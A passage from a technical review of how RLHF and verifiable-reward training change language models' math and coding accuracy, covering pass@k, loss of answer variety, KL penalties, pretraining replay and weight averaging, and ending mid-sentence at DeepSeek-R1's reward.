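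The order of training also differed. Qwen3-32B had already learned to solve hard problems when its general stage began, so that stage could erode the skill. NVIDIA's models went through RLHF first and relearned any lost skill in the later math and code stages. The two-mode 8-billion-parameter model, for instance, scored 75.0 on AIME 2025 after RLHF and 81.9 after math training. Wang and colleagues tried the opposite order in an early study and concluded that RLHF should come first, because math training then started from a higher score and needed fewer steps. That result doesn't show how much RLHF lowers the math accuracy of a model that has already finished math training. The closest evidence is their comparison of reward models, which used a policy already trained on math and code. The smaller reward models led to worse math accuracy than the largest one, which suggests that a weak reward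 model is riskier than a strong one at the end of training.

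## Loss of variety between samples and its cost to pass@k

After RLHF, a model tends to give much the same answer each time it is asked the same question. This does no harm to a person who reads one answer, and may help them, but it is a problem for people who draw many answers and check them, because ten near-copies of a wrong solution are no more useful than one. The best measurements of this loss of variety under chat reward models come from summaries, and there is little direct evidence that it hurts results in math or code. There is much more evidence of harm for verifiable rewards. On math benchmarks, training with them usually raises accuracy on one attempt, while the share of problems solved within hundreds of attempts stays level or falls.

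### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose model A solves every problem in a benchmark with probability 0.3 per sample. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. Model B always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 40%. B scores higher with one attempt, but A scores higher with two because its pass@2 is 51%.

Training against a chat reward model can turn A into a model much like B. If correct answers to a problem score $\Delta$ points more than wrong ones, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose A's correct answers score one point higher than its wrong ones on 40% of the problems and one point lower on the other 60%. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model solves problems in the first group 98.5% of the time and those in the second 0.3% of the time. Its pass@1 rises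 from 30% to 39.6%, but its pass@10 falls from 97% to 41.7%.

On any one problem, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that a single sample is correct, so it rises whenever $p$ does. Losing variety among correct answers therefore doesn't lower pass@k. A model that writes the same correct proof ten times still has a pass@10 of 100%. Average pass@k falls only if training lowers $p$ on some problems.

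At large k, pass@k depends mostly on problems that the model rarely solves. If the probability $p$ that a single sample solves one of these problems rises from 0.01% to 0.3%, pass@1 on that problem hardly changes, but pass@1024 goes from 10% to 95%.

### Why training on a reward narrows the answers

The best policy reweights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, so high-scoring answers crowd out the rest. The KL penalty slows this down, but it is small even when the policy drops most answers. A policy that keeps only answers holding 1% of the reference model's probability, in their original proportions, has a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. Gao and colleagues reached divergences well above that in their experiments on over-optimization.

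A chat reward model gives nearly every answer a different score, so without a penalty the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer. A verifiable reward gives every correct answer the same score, so infinitely many policies earn the full reward, as Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. A KL penalty that shrinks toward zero picks out one of these policies, the starting model restricted to its correct answers, which keeps the original mix of correct solutions.

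Real training often produces a narrower range of solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) attributes this to chance. A solution that happens to be sampled more often gets more reinforcement, which makes it more likely to be sampled again, and nothing in the usual objective corrects the imbalance.

A model that learns to prefer one approach on the training problems may carry that preference over to test problems where the approach fails, which could lower pass@k. The preference would not affect pass@k if it stayed within the training problems.

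### What chat reward models do to variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the variety of a model's outputs before and after RLHF. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model at temperature 1.

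The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. Best-of-16 sampling with the reward model did not have that effect on wording or meaning, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone does not explain it.

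Kirk and colleagues then varied the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 1 to test whether a stronger penalty would preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Higher penalties instead gave less varied and generally worse summaries of the same post. The team offers no theoretical explanation.

They did not test math or code. On general instruction following, they found no meaningful differences between models with the same measures, perhaps because the measures suit short texts and RLHF models write longer ones. Variety of wording also doesn't predict pass@k well, since sixteen differently worded solutions can share the same mistaken idea.

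Supervised fine-tuning also changes variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a controlled study of the usual pipeline, found that the supervised and reward-based steps affect variety differently, depending on whether it is measured over single tokens or whole answers.

For code there is one direct measurement, and it goes the other way: Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model kept its gain from conversational RLHF at pass@100.

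### Base and chat models on code

Comparisons of released models are less favorable to chat training. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The base models did worse on a single sample, but on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems, all three matched or overtook their instruction-tuned versions as the number of samples grew.

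Models can score close to 100% on those two benchmarks, and the gap between two models must shrink as both approach that limit. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reaches a pass@200 of 95.0% on HumanEval+. LiveCodeBench leaves more room for models to differ, and only the DeepSeek pair showed the effect there. These comparisons also mix the reward model's effect with that of the rest of post-training.

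Two further experiments suggest that variety in the ideas behind the programs matters. In the first, GPT-4o-mini wrote five plans for each of 75 contest problems, then 25 programs from each plan. Most plans led to programs that nearly all passed or nearly all failed, so if every sample starts from the same bad plan, drawing more samples hardly helps. In the second, a language model judged whether pairs of programs used the same idea. Across models and search methods, the more the ideas varied, the larger the gain from pass@1 to pass@200.

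### Verifiable rewards and the limits of the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on checked answers lets a model solve problems its base model cannot, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with versions that other developers had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correctness. They sampled each model and its trained version with the same prompt, at temperature 0.6 and without worked examples.

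The trained models led at small k, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of samples and then passed them on every math benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at pass@128. Two models known for high AIME scores started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but eventually lost the lead. As training went on, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. The team reports the same pattern for code and questions about images.

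Lucky guesses can inflate math scores at large k. On AIME, pure guessing would give a pass@1024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These small samples suggest that guessing does not explain the base models' lead, though they can't rule out that it contributes.

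The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a similar test. Alibaba started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger model's answers, then continued training it on math and code queries, either with reinforcement learning or with on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher. NVIDIA used on-policy distillation to recover math accuracy in Nemotron-Cascade 2.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@64 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@64 | GPU hours |
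|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by about 13 points on both exams and left pass@64 unchanged. Distillation raised pass@64 by one problem per exam, where a score of 90.0 means 27 of 30 problems solved. That difference is too small to be strong evidence, but it agrees with the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation could extend what a model can solve while reinforcement learning did not.

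### When reinforcement learning widens coverage

Several later papers found gains at larger k. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their base versions up to pass@16, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead shrank. Sixteen samples are too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim, since the base models in their study often needed far more to catch up.

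In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning only made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. The order of training may therefore matter, though 32 samples is again a modest number.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to reconcile the findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had included little of the task and the training problems were at the limit of what the model could do. Pretraining data contains a lot of ordinary math and code, so reinforcement learning has little room to raise pass@128 on those subjects.

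Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for this view in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT by GRPO on 48,000 math problems. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in math. But on BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised Qwen's pass@1024 by 17 points, to 51.0%, and its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet rose even though its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change in coverage on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

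The Qwen model answered each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after, and the answers were grouped by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used the same binary search all 16 times.

Although the trained model dropped some strategies, 12.7% of its answers used one that had not appeared among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new to the model, since a larger sample from the base model might have included them.

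One explanation treats solving a problem as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Training makes the model favor strategies that worked on many training problems, and the model then favors them on similar test problems too. If none of these strategies works on a test problem, the model stops solving it. Coverage grows when training favors a strategy that a problem needs and that the base model almost never tried.

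They prove a version of this for an idealized model in which a valid strategy always succeeds. Suppose training removes every valid strategy on at least 10% of a benchmark's problems, and the base model's chance of picking a valid strategy is above 0.36% on at least 97.5% of the benchmark's problems. Then the base model's pass@1024 is more than 5 points higher than the trained model's, regardless of how training changed pass@1.

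### Who bears the cost

Model B from the example is better for a person who asks a chatbot one question and reads one answer, because only pass@1 matters to them. Model A is better for someone who can easily test many answers. A programmer with a test suite can run ten of A's programs and has a 97% chance that at least one passes, whereas asking B again after its first program fails doesn't help.

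In contest programming, Wang, Cassano and colleagues discarded any program that failed the few example tests printed with each problem, which only partially check correctness. With this filter, base models almost always beat the pass@1 of their instruction-tuned versions. The base models were less accurate on average, but the filter removed many of their failures.

Loss of variety also affects developers who sample solutions to build training data. Pang and colleagues drew 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem to build their training pairs, and a problem with no correct solution among the 30 cannot provide a preferred solution for a pair. When answers are hard to check, as with many open-ended questions, the extra correct solutions in a varied sample are hard to find, and much of the advantage of variety disappears.

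### Attempts to restore variety

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy. In Wang and colleagues' tests at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, pass@k improved with temperature and then seemed to level off. This may be because a higher temperature makes the model more likely to try a rare approach but also more likely to make mistakes in carrying it out. For example, suppose a problem needs an approach that the model picks 1% of the time, followed by ten steps that it gets right 95% of the time each, and that every choice is between two options. At temperature 1, a sample succeeds 0.6% of the time. At 1.5, the model picks the right approach 4.5% of the time but gets each step right only 88% of the time, so the success rate is 1.2%. At 2, the success rate is still 1.2%, but accuracy on a problem that needs only the ten steps has dropped to 13%, from 60% at temperature 1.

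PlanSearch, a method from Wang, Cassano and colleagues, varies the plans instead. The model lists observations about a problem, combines them in different ways, and writes a separate plan and program from each combination. On recent LiveCodeBench problems it beat ordinary repeated sampling by a wide margin.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@200, repeated sampling | pass@200, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
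| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

So these chat models could still produce many correct solutions that repeated sampling missed. The exception is o1-mini, a reasoning model that already uses many tokens on each answer. However, PlanSearch lowered pass@1 for several models and used about 1,400 tokens per program instead of 240. When compared at the same number of tokens, it did better only with at least 10,000 tokens per problem.

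Other methods change the training, and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts the existing ones into bonuses for higher entropy, objectives that target pass@k directly, and changes to the data or the training schedule. Targeting pass@k shifts the effort toward hard problems. If $p$ is the chance that one sample solves a problem, the slope of $1-(1-p)^k$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. At $k = 10$, a small increase in $p$ therefore raises pass@k by 9.1 times that increase on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, but by only 0.02 times that increase on one that it solves half the time. Ordinary training gives both increases equal weight.

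Lochab, Li and Zhang's method pushes the policy to spread its probability evenly over correct answers. On three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to 10 points (three problems), with a competitive pass@1. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) brings back kinds of correct solution that the base model could already write. It reports a better balance of accuracy and variety than earlier methods on six math benchmarks. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces GRPO with a method that tries random changes to the model's weights and moves toward the ones that score well. It reports broader coverage than GRPO.

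These training methods require knowing which answers are correct. A chat reward model doesn't provide that information, so a developer who used one to keep many high-scoring answers might preserve a variety of wrong ones. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may be the better one to sample from when drawing many answers and rejecting the bad ones.

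## Experiments with KL penalties, pretraining data and weight averaging

Developers can limit how much training on a chat reward changes a model by penalizing drift in its outputs, continuing to train it on ordinary text, or averaging its weights with those of an earlier version. These methods reduce the drops in score on some benchmarks but usually also lower the reward. Few experiments have tested them on math or code, and in those, the methods reversed gains about as readily as losses.

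### Pretraining text mixed into PPO

The plain PPO version of InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues responded by continuing to train on GPT-3's pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Their method, PPO-ptx, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

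The first part is the ordinary RLHF objective, with β = 0.02. The second part rewards the policy for giving high probability to random passages $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data. The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote.

The KL penalty applies to answers to the training prompts, and it stays small even if the policy drops most of the reference model's answers. Up to a constant, the pretraining term is the negative of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the pretraining text to the policy. That divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for some passage in the text approaches zero, so the term discourages the policy from forgetting how to continue any kind of document in the text, including any math and code.

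The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested with worked examples in the prompt. F1 and BLEU measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with numbers (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
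| HellaSwag, commonsense (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain PPO scored well below the SFT model on the first three benchmarks. On HellaSwag, it scored slightly above the SFT model, which was already below GPT-3. The SFT column is only an approximate baseline because the PPO runs started from other supervised models, which had trained for fewer epochs with some pretraining text mixed in. PPO-ptx recovered most of the losses, but without worked examples it still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

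Labelers liked the PPO-ptx models about as much as the plain PPO ones, but PPO-ptx did worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. At 1.3 billion parameters, 54.6% of the plain PPO model's answers were true, compared with 29.7% for PPO-ptx and 31.2% for GPT-3. The difference between the two PPO models was much smaller at 175 billion parameters, with 75.5% for plain PPO and 71.2% for PPO-ptx. Pretraining text contains misconceptions as well as skills, so the pretraining term in PPO-ptx may preserve both.

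The protection also weakened with longer training. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

### Why a larger KL penalty was not enough

Mixing in pretraining text takes extra computation and access to the original data, so Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace it. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining term and raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Computing the penalty against GPT-3 instead of the supervised model made little difference. With β at its default, a pretraining coefficient of 20 or more reversed the performance losses on the same model.

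A likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the training prompts. About 2.6% of the prompts in the reward model's data asked a question about a supplied passage, which is what SQuADv2 tests. A policy could stay close to the reference model on story requests and brainstorming while its answers to reading questions changed a lot.

Even when training included pretraining text, human ratings on the ordinary task were best with a KL penalty coefficient β of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at β = 0 and β = 2.

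### What the InstructGPT losses imply for math and code

The InstructGPT evaluations included no math or code benchmark, so they give no direct evidence that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at either. The closest benchmark is DROP, whose questions draw on numbers in a passage, such as which age group in a city was the second largest. Plain PPO scored 8 points below the SFT model on DROP.

That drop may not reflect worse reasoning. The F1 measure compares the answer with a short reference, so a correct answer given in a friendly sentence loses points. The SFT model scored 35.9 with worked examples in the prompt and 15.8 without them, so answer format has a large effect on this test.

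The result that does carry over is that RLHF lowered scores on tasks its prompts barely covered, and a KL penalty measured on those prompts did not prevent this. Math and code were also rare in the training data, so RLHF could have side effects on them too, though not necessarily harmful ones. Anthropic's larger code models, which also trained mostly on conversation, passed more tests after RLHF.

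### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

A developer who has already finished RLHF can still undo part of it. If $\theta_0$ stands for the model's weights before RLHF and $\theta$ for the weights after, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Weight averaging needs no further training, and the developer can try many values of the mixing weight α with little compute. It limits the change in the weights instead of the change in the answers, so it covers every kind of prompt at once. A half-and-half blend of two networks isn't guaranteed to behave like a compromise between them, but it often does when both come from the same starting model.

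Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared weight averaging with many other remedies. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on shared chatbot conversations, then trained it in rounds against a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was trained on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest.

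As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while commonsense scores rose and then fell. The team tried stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, restricting training to a small set of added parameters (LoRA), and penalizing differences from the starting model's predictions. All of these reduced the drops in benchmark scores but also lowered the reward. To compare the methods, the team plotted each benchmark score against the reward achieved. At a given reward, weight averaging usually preserved more of the benchmark score than the other methods.

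They also tested the two remedies from InstructGPT, a KL penalty and replay of pretraining text. With PPO, KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 partly reduced the performance losses, but weight averaging preserved more performance at the same reward. Replaying up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data worked better than averaging on reading comprehension, but worse on commonsense and translation. The replayed text was only about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it may have left out much of what the model needed to keep. Replay worked best on reading comprehension, which agrees with the InstructGPT results.

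Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduced the losses without hurting the reward. By their formula, that model is 80% starting model and 20% RLHF model. Such a blend seems unlikely to keep all of the reward, so they may have reversed the two weights in their description.

They also found that averaging only the first third of the layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. Their explanation is that early layers compute basic features of language that chat and other tasks share, so averaging two versions of those features helps both. A method that chooses a separate α for each third of the network raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained with DPO, from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. These tests included no math or code either.

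### Merging at every training step

Lu, Yu and colleagues at Alibaba (2024) report the missing scores in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. They trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Their math score averages results on GSM8K, on 101 arithmetic problems from Math401 and on 250 word problems from Math23K. Their code score averages pass@1 on HumanEval and three other sets of programming problems.

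They wanted the benefits of averaging without its cost in reward, so they built it into the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. An ordinary optimizer computes a change $\Delta\theta$ at each step and adds it to the weights. The team's best version, OnDARE, uses

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,F(\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{base}}),$$

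where $F$ keeps a random selection of the entries and sets the others to zero. The last term is the change that supervised fine-tuning made to the base model. At each step, the optimizer therefore adds a tiny push in the direction that supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights. This isn't the same as pulling the policy back to the SFT model, since the push continues in the same direction wherever the policy has gone. The team had first tried merging the whole policy with the SFT model at every step, but found this unstable.

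The table compares OnDARE with plain DPO, with DPO at the best β found in a search from 0.00001 to 1, and with simple weight averaging after training.

| Model | Score | Before DPO | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, tuned β | Averaged afterwards | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Math | 37.3 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 36.5 |
| | Code | 7.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
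| Qwen1.5-7B | Math | 65.5 | 69.3 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 69.4 |
| | Code | 23.0 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 22.9 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 67.8 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| | Code | 39.5 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 39.1 | 38.0 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 24.9 |

Plain DPO raised math scores on all three models and did not lower the average over all the benchmarks on any of them. Lu and colleagues tested nine safeguards on each model, including the ones in the table. In 23 of the 27 combinations, the safeguarded model scored lower on math than the model trained with plain DPO.

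Qwen1.5-7B shows the pattern most clearly. DPO raised its math score by 3.8 points and lowered its code score by 0.9. Eight of the nine safeguards reduced the math gain, and all nine scored higher than plain DPO on code. Both effects are expected from methods that keep a model near its starting point.

Most of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The math score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, mainly because of the 101 arithmetic problems. Most of the 3.8-point gain comes from the 250 problems in Math23K. On GSM8K alone, the score rose from 56.4% to 58.8% with plain DPO and fell back to 56.2% with the tuned β. The team also picked each method's settings by grid search, which favors methods with more settings to try.

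OnDARE was the most successful of the nine by the team's own criteria, with the highest benchmark average on every model and chat scores at or above those of plain DPO. Its math scores matched plain DPO's on the two larger models and were 1.3 points lower on the smallest. Merging every 5 to 200 steps instead of every step mainly reduced the chat scores and had less effect on the benchmark average. This suggests frequent merging helps the model earn reward more than it prevents forgetting. With IPO, a relative of DPO, the online optimizers had lower benchmark averages than the ordinary one.

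The Alibaba runs do not show whether any of these methods could prevent a serious loss, because DPO barely changed the model's scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 79.15% on GSM8K both before and after DPO, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only about 1 point. In the *SimPO* experiments, the same model lost 19 points on GSM8K after DPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

### Turning β down

Lu and colleagues also tested DPO with almost no KL constraint. DPO predicts an 88% chance that the labeler prefers a response whose implied score is two points higher than the other's. At β = 0.1, a two-point lead requires the log-probability margin between the responses to move 20 nats from the reference model's. At β = 0.001, it requires 2,000 nats, so the loss keeps changing the model long after it has learned the preference.

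On Qwen1.5-7B, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001, which left the model nearly unconstrained, reduced the average benchmark score. The score on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, also fell to 6.25, below the model's 6.97 before DPO. OnTIES, a version of the merging optimizer that keeps the largest entries instead of random ones, still scored above 6.9 at β = 0.001. Raising β improved the benchmark average but lowered the chat scores.

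The sweep reports only the benchmark average, so the effect on math and code is unknown. In PPO experiments by Ivison and colleagues, a weaker KL penalty lowered GSM8K accuracy when the reward model was small.

### Training without a KL penalty

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, by contrast, gained on math and code during an RLHF stage with no KL penalty at all. Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO, normalizing each reward within the group of answers to the same prompt:

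$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training then makes answers with positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and answers with negative $\hat A_i$ less likely. Without a KL penalty, the small learning rate, the number of steps and the behavior of the reward model limit drift.

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting better than supervised training because the policy trains on its own answers. It keeps producing its old behaviors, which survive if they still earn reward. The researchers accept that forgetting can still happen if a new reward conflicts sharply with an old one, for example if one stage rewards short answers and another rewards detailed step-by-step reasoning.

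In one comparison that comes close to testing the KL penalty directly, the team trained its two-mode 8-billion-parameter model against the 72-billion-parameter reward model, with and without a set of stabilizing techniques. The starting scores are from the same model before RLHF.

| Setup | Steps | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | | 70.0 | 83.6 | 72.8 | 59.2 |
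| KL coefficient 0.001, plus two other techniques | 500 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 73.8 | 68.6 |
| None of the three | 600 | 91.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 68.5 |

The two trained models have almost the same chat score and nearly equal math and code scores. The largest gap, 1.2 points on AIME 2025, is about a third of one problem. However, the runs differ in three techniques, so a benefit from one could in principle hide harm from another.

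By contrast, training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to collapse. Wang and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty effectively remedied early collapses. All their published runs against this model include the penalty, so they don't show how much it helped. It wasn't sufficient, though, because a run with the penalty alone reached its best usable checkpoint at step 350.

The other techniques extended the run much further. Standard GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so a long answer counts no more than a short one. NVIDIA's usual recipe averages over all tokens instead, which gives long answers more weight. Going back to the standard version limited the growth in answer length and moved the best checkpoint to step 550. The team then passed the normalized rewards through a function that squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1,

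$$\tilde r_i = \tanh\!\left(\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}\right),$$

so that one answer with a freakishly high score could not dominate an update. This moved the best checkpoint to step 950.

Across these three runs, longer training raised the Arena-Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8 with no clear change in math or code. AIME 2025 stayed between 51.2 and 53.2, and LiveCodeBench v5 between 50.1 and 50.8. The team recommends the techniques only when training shows signs of instability.

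This advice conflicts less with the older results than it seems to. InstructGPT trained every policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and human ratings were lower when the KL penalty was zero. A 72-billion-parameter reward model that scores unfamiliar answers sensibly makes the penalty less necessary. The policies and training algorithms also differed greatly, so reward model size may not fully explain the difference. NVIDIA returned to a KL penalty in Nemotron-Cascade 2, but that model's results are weak evidence about the penalty's effect because NVIDIA also changed the reward model and the treatment of length.

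### Does the penalty protect accuracy or slow optimization?

In theory, a KL penalty mostly determines how far the policy moves along a fixed accuracy curve. A larger β can stop the model before accuracy starts to fall, but it can't correct a reward that scores wrong solutions above right ones. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping, which fits this view.

If a KL penalty only slows the rise in reward, two runs that reach the same reward should have the same accuracy, whatever their KL coefficients. Comparing a penalized run with an unpenalized one at the same number of steps can't test this, because the penalized run usually has a lower reward at that point.

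The available comparisons at similar chat scores show little sign that a KL penalty gives math and coding accuracy extra protection. For Qwen1.5-7B, plain DPO and DPO with a tuned β both scored 11.7 on AlpacaEval 2, and the tuned version was 1.9 points lower on math and 0.9 higher on code. NVIDIA's runs with and without the penalty scored nearly the same on everything. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the tuned β gave 1.9 points more on math, but 1 point less on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.8 less on code. The judge's inconsistency alone shifts AlpacaEval 2 scores by about 0.5 points, so the chat scores in these comparisons are only approximately matched.

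PPO-ptx is the clearest case of a method that protected abilities rather than only slowing their loss. It recovered most of the performance lost in InstructGPT training, and labelers stayed about as satisfied. Unlike a KL penalty on the training prompts, it included examples of the abilities that developers wanted to keep. A KL penalty could protect math ability in a similar way if developers measured it on math prompts. Pinsker's inequality would then limit the change in accuracy on those prompts, as long as the divergence stayed small.

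Slowing optimization is still worthwhile when it prevents collapse. The nearly unconstrained Qwen1.5-7B model was worse at chat and on the benchmark average, and a developer who looked only at the training loss might not have noticed.

### Restoring math after training

Developers can also repair a drop in math accuracy after training. NVIDIA did this in Nemotron-Cascade 2 through on-policy distillation from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The method resembles a KL penalty toward the starting model, except that it uses math prompts and is applied after accuracy has dropped. It needs no pretraining data, and it should work equally well on a drop caused by a chat reward if the developer has kept a checkpoint that was better at math.

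## Experiments that change the prompts and rewards

Developers who expect a chat reward model to damage math or coding accuracy can change how they use the reward model without changing the training algorithm. They can stop using it to score math and code prompts, pair it with a verifier (a program that checks the answer), or change when and for how long they train against it.

The strongest evidence is for using verifiers. When Meta reran the same training without its verifiers, math gains were smaller and scores on one kind of code test collapsed. The Tulu 3 project got lower GSM8K accuracy when it added a reward model's scores to a verifier's. Developers only briefly describe the early runs behind NVIDIA's exclusion of math prompts, DeepSeek's limit on preference-reward steps and most decisions about the order of stages.

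### Leaving math and code prompts out

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models improved on AIME during an RLHF stage that used no math or competitive-programming prompts. Wang and colleagues removed those prompts because they expected the reward model's scores to be less reliable on them than the answer checks in later stages. In early runs that kept the math prompts, AIME 2025 scores fell 2%.

The team reports this result in one sentence, without the scores of the runs it compared. The figure could mean 2 points or 2% of the score. A 2-point difference on a 30-problem exam is 0.6 of a problem, which is at least 1.4 times the standard error due to randomness in the answers if the team averaged 64 answers per problem, as in its published tests. The result is therefore suggestive. The team reports no matching test for code prompts.

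The team also restricted RLHF to prompts from the reward model's preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or led to collapse. It left out math partly for the same reason.

Ivison and colleagues saw the opposite on easier problems, where PPO training on GSM8K questions gave large gains with their biggest reward models. A large reward model may be able to tell correct grade-school solutions from incorrect ones. AIME answers from a reasoning model are harder to judge, and NVIDIA's reward model normally did not see the reasoning trace.

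DeepSeek kept math prompts in the last training stage of R1 but did not let a reward model score them. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the reward for that stage as

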